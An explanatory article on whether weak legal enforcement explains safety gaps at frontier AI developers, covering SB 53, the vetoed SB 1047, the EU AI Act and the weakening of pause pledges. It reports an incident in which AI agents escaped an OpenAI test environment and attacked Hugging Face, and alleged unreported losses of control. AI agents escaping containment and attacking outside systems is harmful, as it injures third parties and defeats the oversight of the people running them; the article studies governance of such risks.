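# Weak external enforcement as an explanation for safety gaps at frontier AI developers

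## What does it mean to blame safety gaps on weak enforcement?

Weak external enforcement is one explanation for why the companies that build the most capable AI models often do less about safety than they said they would. On this account, for most of the time since 2023 no regulator or court could make these companies keep their safety promises, so the companies kept them late, in part or not at all. This claim is easier to accept than to test, because "safety gap" and "enforcement" each cover several things and the claim comes in weaker and stronger versions.

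### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws often define the term more precisely, using computing power. For example, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

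The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers only eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, China's Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and France's Mistral.

Many developers have published a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have one. The list includes all of the eight companies in the index except Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

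In a typical framework, the company promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The company tests its models against that threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches it, the company must guard the model's weights (the trained numbers that a thief could copy) more closely and add safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release or stops development. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a "High" threshold that requires safeguards before release and a "Critical" one that requires them during development.

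METR found misuse safeguards in all twelve frameworks but capability thresholds in only nine. All twelve also allow for later revision, so a developer can change a commitment instead of breaking it.

### Three kinds of safety gap

A safety gap is the difference between what a developer does and what a stated standard requires. The standard may be the developer's own promise, a legal duty or a list of minimum measures written by an outside party.

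Pledges to pause are one example of a broken promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems neared specified danger thresholds. A company that rewrites a promise before it comes due has not violated the current version, so the gap is between its conduct and what it said earlier.

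So far, a breach of duty has only been alleged. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. SB 53 legally requires the company to follow that framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejects the claim. The company reads its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods, but concedes that the wording is ambiguous. Nolan reported no official finding either way.

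A developer can also leave a measure out of its framework from the start. Six of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover the risk that a model could automate AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. Meta's framework, in the version that METR compared, covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so Meta would not violate it by failing to test for automated AI research. That failure would be a gap when judged against an outside list of minimum measures, but an authority that could enforce only the framework could not act on it.

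### What enforcement consists of

Enforcement needs a duty, a way to detect breaches, an authority entitled to act, and a consequence. SB 53 has all four, at least on paper. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it. To help detect breaches, the law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents (a category that mostly requires physical harm or catastrophic damage) to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. It also protects employees who report violations. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Since a company needs revenue above $500 million to count as large, one maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

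For a year, AI developers had duties under the EU's AI Act that no authority could enforce. The duties apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later, as Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

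Detection is the hardest part of enforcement for outsiders to supply, and a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) got out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

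A developer may also notice more problems than it reports. State lawyers allege that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out over an issue every major lab has found.

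### A ladder of obligations

Obligations on developers run from promises with no legal force to a requirement of permission. Five rungs are enough to place the main regimes.

1. A bare pledge. Breaking it costs a developer some reputation and nothing else. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, belong here. So does the US federal arrangement of June 2026 for giving the government early access to models, which companies may join or ignore, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine regimes, makes clear.

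2. A pledge whose breach someone can pursue as a deceptive statement. Nobody had to make the promise, but consumer law forbids misleading people with it. California's suit against OpenAI works partly this way: the state argues that the company's assurances about secure testing misled the public, and it seeks $2,500 per violation. Private groups can try the same route. Four of them rely on the same statute against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

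3. A duty to publish a framework and follow it. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all of this type, and the Illinois law adds compulsory evaluation by outsiders. The developer still writes the content. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's demand as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

4. A duty to reach a set standard. Here the law fixes at least part of what the developer must achieve. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have stood on this rung; among other things it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between this rung and the one below, because signatories define their own levels of risk but must make them measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

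5. Approval before release. Neither the United States nor the EU requires it for frontier models. OpenAI argued for licensing in 2023, and the White House briefly considered a compulsory review in spring 2026 before it settled for the voluntary arrangement. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but a developer does not need its permission to launch.

A duty high on the ladder may constrain a company less than a lower one if violations of the higher duty are poorly detected and a determined prosecutor enforces the lower one. California brought its case against OpenAI under general unfair-competition and nuisance law, and it is asking the court to order changes to the company's practices and the surrender of profits. That could cost OpenAI far more than a few maximum penalties under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the SB 53 approach as trusting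 companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they claim. If so, the approach depends heavily on whether those bodies carry out the verification.

### How much is the explanation meant to explain?

The weakest version of the claim is that weak enforcement is one contributing cause of safety gaps. It predicts that developers will keep a commitment somewhat more closely once somebody can enforce it, though large gaps may remain. Only a finding that enforcement makes no difference would count against this version, so it is the safest to hold and the least informative.

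Calling weak enforcement the main cause is a riskier claim, because it implies that enforcement explains most of the observable variation in safety gaps. Companies under the same law should then behave similarly, keeping the same enforced promises and neglecting the same unenforced ones, even if their cultures are very different. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI a failing grade, although both are American companies. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since the grades cover much that no law requires.

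The strongest version of this explanation is that better enforcement would close the gaps. If that is right, developers will almost always comply with a well-enforced duty. A duty that they kept failing to meet for reasons other than reluctance would refute it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex offers a possible example. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods, and relies on stand-in tests while it develops better ones. The threat of a fine could make a company run those tests more carefully, but would not by itself make them conclusive.

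Laws like SB 53 may also fail to close gaps because a developer that fears penalties can respond by promising less. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. With weaker promises, recorded breaches would fall without the public being any better protected, and this would look like success in a study that measured only compliance with frameworks.

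### Four ways to test it

The obvious test is to compare the same developers before and after a law takes effect, as SB 53 did in January 2026. But much else changed around that time. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and in July Hugging Face was attacked. Either event could have made developers more careful even without a law. The EU allows a somewhat cleaner test because its duties took effect a year before its enforcement powers, though companies knew when enforcement would begin and could prepare for it.

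Comparing jurisdictions avoids the problem of time but introduces the problem of spillover. A developer can train a model once and sell it in many countries, so a safeguard it adds for European regulators may well protect users in Texas too. A strict law could therefore have a large effect that no comparison between Europe and Texas would reveal.

One can also compare the enforced and unenforced duties of a single company, which holds its culture and budget constant. For example, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models, but only encourages it to report those involving its other models. The law also requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but does not require it to hire any.

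The main confounder is selection, because legislators tend to require what companies already do. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to industry practice, became law. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks. Companies may therefore comply well with such a duty for reasons that have little to do with the law.

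The remaining comparison is between companies under the same law. If they behave differently, something other than the law must be affecting them, but it is hard to identify because the companies also differ in size, money and conviction. Under a law like SB 53, their obligations differ too. Each must follow its own framework, so a developer with a detailed framework has more ways to breach it than one with a vague framework.

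Better detection can distort any of these tests by making conduct look worse. If a new law exposes incidents that developers would once have kept quiet, the count can rise even where developers have become more careful. Specific commitments with deadlines are a better measure than incident counts, because outsiders can often check whether the developer met them.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

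METR and CSIS supply most of the dates before July 2026.

- September 2023: A developer pilots the first safety framework, and several others begin to publish their own.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models take effect, without enforcement powers.
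- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which comes into force in January 2026.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act. In the same month President Trump orders the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- June 2026: The White House sets up voluntary federal access to models before their release.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face.
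- August 2026: The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August. The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- 16 November 2026: California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sues OpenAI.

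## Why would a developer do less when nobody can compel it?

Weak enforcement can explain safety gaps only if developers gain something by leaving safeguards out. Economics offers two reasons they might. A company tends to underspend on preventing harm to other people, and a company with close rivals is at a disadvantage when it takes precautions that they skip. A large enough penalty can outweigh both incentives.

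### Who bears the harm and who pays for the delay

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safeguard would cost a developer $50 million by delaying a release, and would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It would prevent an average of $100 million of harm, so it would be worth its cost to society. But if four-fifths of the damage would fall on outsiders, the developer would spend $50 million to save itself an average of $20 million. A developer that considered only its own finances would leave the safeguard out even if it had no competitors.

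Lawsuits can make a developer pay for some of the losses it causes outsiders, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. That limit matters for the accidents that safety frameworks mainly address. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

The burden of precautions, by contrast, falls on the developer straight away. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new system for monitoring models during training and testing uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

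### A game between two developers

Competition makes the problem worse. Imagine that two developers, A and B, must each apply or skip a safeguard. The numbers below are what each developer gets, excluding any harm to outsiders.

| | B applies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 13 |
| **A skips** | A 13, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B applies the safeguard, A gets 13 by skipping it and 10 by applying it. If B skips, A gets 8 by skipping and 6 by applying. Whatever B does, A does better by skipping, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip and get 8 each, although each would have got 10 if both had applied the safeguard.

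Skipping the safeguard gains a developer 3 if its rival applies it and 2 if its rival skips it, so an expected penalty above 3 for skipping would make applying it the better choice in both cases. Both developers would then apply the safeguard and get 10 each, and neither would be penalized. A developer can therefore sincerely want a rule that restricts it, provided that the rule restricts its rival too.

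A smaller penalty can leave the careful developer worse off than the careless one. With a penalty of 2.5, a developer whose rival applies the safeguard still gains by skipping it (10.5 against 10), but a developer whose rival skips it now does better to apply it (6 against 5.5). The game then settles with one developer applying the safeguard and the other skipping it. A penalty that reaches only one of them has a similar effect. If A faces a penalty of 4 and B faces none, A applies the safeguard, B skips it, and A ends up with 6 instead of the 8 it would have had without the law. Developers have this case in mind when they worry about competitors abroad.

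Developers might also escape the dilemma without a regulator. Suppose A promises to apply the safeguard for as long as B does, and B cannot skip it unnoticed. B can then expect a payoff of 13 only briefly before A retaliates and both fall to 8. This bargain requires no fines, but each company must be able to see what the other is doing, and both must prefer a world where both apply the safeguard to one where neither does.

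Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that today's situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the game, this could be represented by giving B 11 instead of 8 when both skip, because B expects to win the race. B would then turn down a deal that gave both companies 10. A regulator could still change B's choice, but the expected penalty would have to exceed 5 instead of 3.

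### How large a fine has to be

The expected penalty is the chance that an authority detects and punishes a breach, multiplied by the fine. In the original game, the fine has to exceed 30 if that chance is 10 percent but only 6 if it is 50 percent, so better detection can substitute for heavier fines.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the expected penalties under real laws. The 10 percent chance of a penalty is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true chance. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives an expected penalty of $100,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of global turnover gives an expected penalty of $150 million for a hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion.

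A company of that size takes in about $137 million a day. If delaying a new model by two weeks cost the company 1 percent of its revenue for that period, it would lose about $19 million. That is almost 200 times the expected penalty under SB 53, but well below the expected EU penalty. If the delay cost 10 percent, the loss would be about $192 million, more than either penalty. So on these assumptions, an SB 53 fine for a single violation would hardly ever justify a delay by itself, while an EU fine sometimes would.

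The formula uses the maximum legal fine, though authorities may impose less, and it counts only one violation. It also leaves out damage to the company's reputation, resignations, lost customers and lawsuits by people who are harmed. Any of these could cost more than $100,000.

Pressure of this kind has produced expensive safeguards. In May 2025, before SB 53 or the EU's duties took effect, Anthropic strengthened the protections on its most capable models, including classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something very much like its framework. Many teams had to cooperate, and a public goal backed by leadership made it awkward for any of them to hold up the work. He thinks the method works for ambitious but achievable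 goals, and that the framework's later goals were not achievable.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The May 2025 protections belonged to level 3, and the company left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic also promised to pause if a model was about to need safeguards that the company did not have.

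Anthropic's promise included an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, of October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer reached or was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

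Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The developer that pauses corresponds to the one in the game that applies the safeguard alone and gets 6. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

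In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems, one of which was measurement. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But even a lengthy laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Such ambiguous results made a poor case for government action.

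Politics was another problem. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models crossed its thresholds, but it found an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The remaining problem was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

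A law that bound every developer would have removed the fear of falling behind, but the biological tests would still have been inconclusive and the highest level of security still unattainable. Karnofsky plays down the role of regulation further, saying that the rewrite mainly corrected design flaws and was not a response to any new realisation that sufficient regulation was unlikely.

One of these flaws would be a problem for a regulator too. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so its staff felt strong pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not think their judgements were unreasonable. But a law that imposed a heavy penalty based on a company's own judgement of its models would create the same pressure, unless outsiders could check that judgement.

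Anthropic replaced the old promise with a smaller set of commitments and more disclosure. It will keep its level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. It now recommends that, once models become more capable, the whole industry adopt security strong enough to resist theft by most states, but it does not promise to do this alone. It thinks these recommendations would work best if outside bodies decided which developers had to argue that their models were safe and whether their arguments were good enough.

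The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.0 required outside review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an outside review.

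A duty to delay survives in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their safety, and delay until it does.

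If a single competitor close behind Anthropic continues development without adequate safeguards, neither duty applies and Anthropic may decide for itself. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it chose, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it committed to "strongly consider" pausing outside the two situations. Even so, Anthropic promises more than the game predicts for a purely selfish developer, which would skip the safeguard even if its rival applied it.

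### Clauses that depend on rivals at the other three companies

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pause pledges. Each company had published a framework in which its obligations depended partly on what other developers did.

OpenAI starts from its full set of safeguards but may lower them if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now takes the reverse approach to its stronger future safeguards, starting with less protection and adding more if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

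The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. The company adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

Meta's commitment to stop depends on its rivals because of how it defined its threshold. In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, the company committed to stop development if a model would "uniquely" enable one of its catastrophic scenarios and it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already provided the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the scenario.

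Developers have also begun to put their voluntary promises and their legal duties in separate documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that deals with Californian and EU requirements, while its Preparedness Framework still covers internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. If authorities can enforce only the compliance documents, a company could abandon a pause pledge in its voluntary framework without breaking any law.

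### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

In the two-developer game, no developer holds back alone, but OpenAI did, at least partly, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on the models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays".

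On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model that had not been involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under a separate pledge in its framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused many Astra workloads but let others continue under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

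Six months earlier, Karnofsky had written that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The pause is a partial counterexample, since it was costly but short and some training continued. OpenAI was also under outside pressure, as SB 53 was in force and US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The episode counts against the idea that only a fine can make a developer stop, but it is little evidence of how a developer would behave with nobody watching.

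Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by mid-August. In 2025 the company had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. At the end of November OpenAI called for shared limits on future models, still arguing that a lab that holds back by itself can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

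### Is the lack of regulation an excuse?

A company that drops a promise has a motive to blame its rivals and the government. Nobody can check whether Anthropic would have kept its pledge if Congress had passed a strict law, so Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence of why it dropped the pledge.

Williams and Freund nevertheless accept much of that explanation. They consider the collective action problem real, had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and prefer an open change to a promise the company would not have kept. But they argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should be campaigning hard for it, and its efforts seem to them to fall short.

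The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that a company cannot fairly cite the absence of rules unless it has been loudly demanding them, and that Anthropic's leaders have rarely done so. He also accuses Anthropic of breaking promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls its employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In the same post, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes that the company and many of its staff had made the early commitments sound far more ironclad than the new policy does.

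If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic benefited from the trust that the pledge brought and withdrew the pledge before it became burdensome to keep. The theory of weak enforcement predicts this behaviour whether or not the company's stated reasons were sincere. The only penalty for breaking the promise was public anger, which Anthropic was willing to bear.

Fear of rivals is a less convincing reason for avoiding promises that are easy to keep. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither would have slowed the company much. Karnofsky defends flexibility in general, arguing that AI changes so fast that a rigid commitment can tie a company to work that turns out to do little for safety. That argument would apply equally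 if the law bound all of Anthropic's competitors.

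## What did California give up when SB 1047 was vetoed?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put the same safety duties on every company that trained a large enough AI model. This would have partly addressed the complaint that a careful developer loses ground to careless ones. The bill, written by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which requires much less of developers.

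### What the final text required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. A company that adapted someone else's model of this size would also have counted as a developer if the extra training used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

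The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and put a written safety and security protocol into effect. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, how it would allow for people modifying the model later, and when it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer then had to follow the protocol,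 publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, as well as to follow their safety protocols. If there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable such a harm, the developer could not have released it, or used it internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. A court would have decided what was reasonable, partly by comparing the developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That comparison would have put pressure on companies with the weakest protocols, though it might also have helped a developer defend poor safeguards that all its rivals shared.

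Much of the rest of the bill dealt with detection. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with these duties, including the duty of care. The attorney general would have had access to the full audit report, and the public would have had a redacted one. The bill would also have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have met that test. The bill would also have protected employees who took their concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, and it counted corporate officers and many contractors and unpaid advisers as employees.

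For a first violation, the main penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations 30 percent. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. But the attorney general could collect the penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction without meeting that condition, and so could have tried to change what a developer was doing before any harm occurred, but usually could not have fined it until afterward.

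### The case for the bill and the case against it

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to write into law commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Some opponents dismissed the dangers as science fiction, but Wiener told KQED that people were already trying to cause these harms, and that the question was whether AI models should make it easier to shut down an electric grid or build a chemical weapon. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments, told Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

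*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of the state, and that frontier models needed federal rules. The bill's best defence against the claim about engineers leaving was that its definition of a developer did not depend on where a company was based, so moving headquarters would not obviously have helped a company avoid it. As for federal rules, Congress had passed none for frontier models, and the bill gave way wherever federal law overrode it.

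Meta and several academic critics worried most about open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Meta feared that developers would stop releasing these models because the bill would hold them responsible for what other people did with them. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that universities and small companies would suffer because they rely on such releases.

The final text met part of this objection. The duty to shut a model down covered only copies that the developer controlled, and a company that retrained an open model heavily enough took on a developer's duties itself. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over lightly modified copies, including those stripped of their safeguards. If an open model would be dangerous without its safeguards and the developer could not keep them in place, the bill might well have prevented the model's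 release. Supporters could reply that this was the bill's purpose, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Clearer drafting would not have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how dangerous open models were likely to become.

Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, also urged Newsom to veto the bill. They thought it put speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms such as misinformation and discrimination, and required tests before anyone had agreed how to do them. Newsom's record weakens the complaint about priorities, because he signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the same month as the veto. The complaint about testing was harder to answer, because audits would have begun in January 2026 but the state had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors. The first auditors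 might have had little more than general "best practices" to follow.

Supporters had some difficulty arguing both that the bill required little and that the state urgently needed it. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described the bill as mostly requiring developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This describes the protocol fairly but omits the duty of reasonable care, under which a court could have found a policy inadequate even if the developer had followed it perfectly. Opponents had reason to see this duty as a new legal risk, and it also went further beyond the companies' existing promises than any other part of the bill.

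### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose its targets and to the evidence behind it.

Newsom argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. This limitation was real, since the state could have lowered the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million cost threshold, so a cheap but dangerous model would have remained outside the law. But the legislature could still have passed another law to cover such models. SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same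 computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Regulating by setting makes sense for harms such as a biased hiring decision, which depend on how a company uses the model. It makes less sense for weapons, because a homework helper and a laboratory assistant may run on the same model, and somebody who wants help with a nerve agent can ask either. SB 53 does not distinguish between settings either.

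Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, and he pointed to work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own administration. The bill did provide for yearly updates to its computing thresholds and guidance, and its supporters feared that the evidence might come too late. In a statement published by Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Newsom did follow up on his demand for evidence with an expert report on frontier AI policy, which the legislature cited in SB 53 as one of its reasons for acting.

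### What SB 53 requires instead

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later bills in several states relied more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature also weakened SB 53 under pressure from the technology industry, giving up provisions on safety and liability.

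SB 53's central duty, to publish a framework and follow it, applies only to large frontier developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, but the law sets no standard for how good the approach must be.

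Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Most of this can go in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model.

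Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The state learns about models the public has never seen through these confidential summaries, but a company that makes only brief assessments will have little to summarise.

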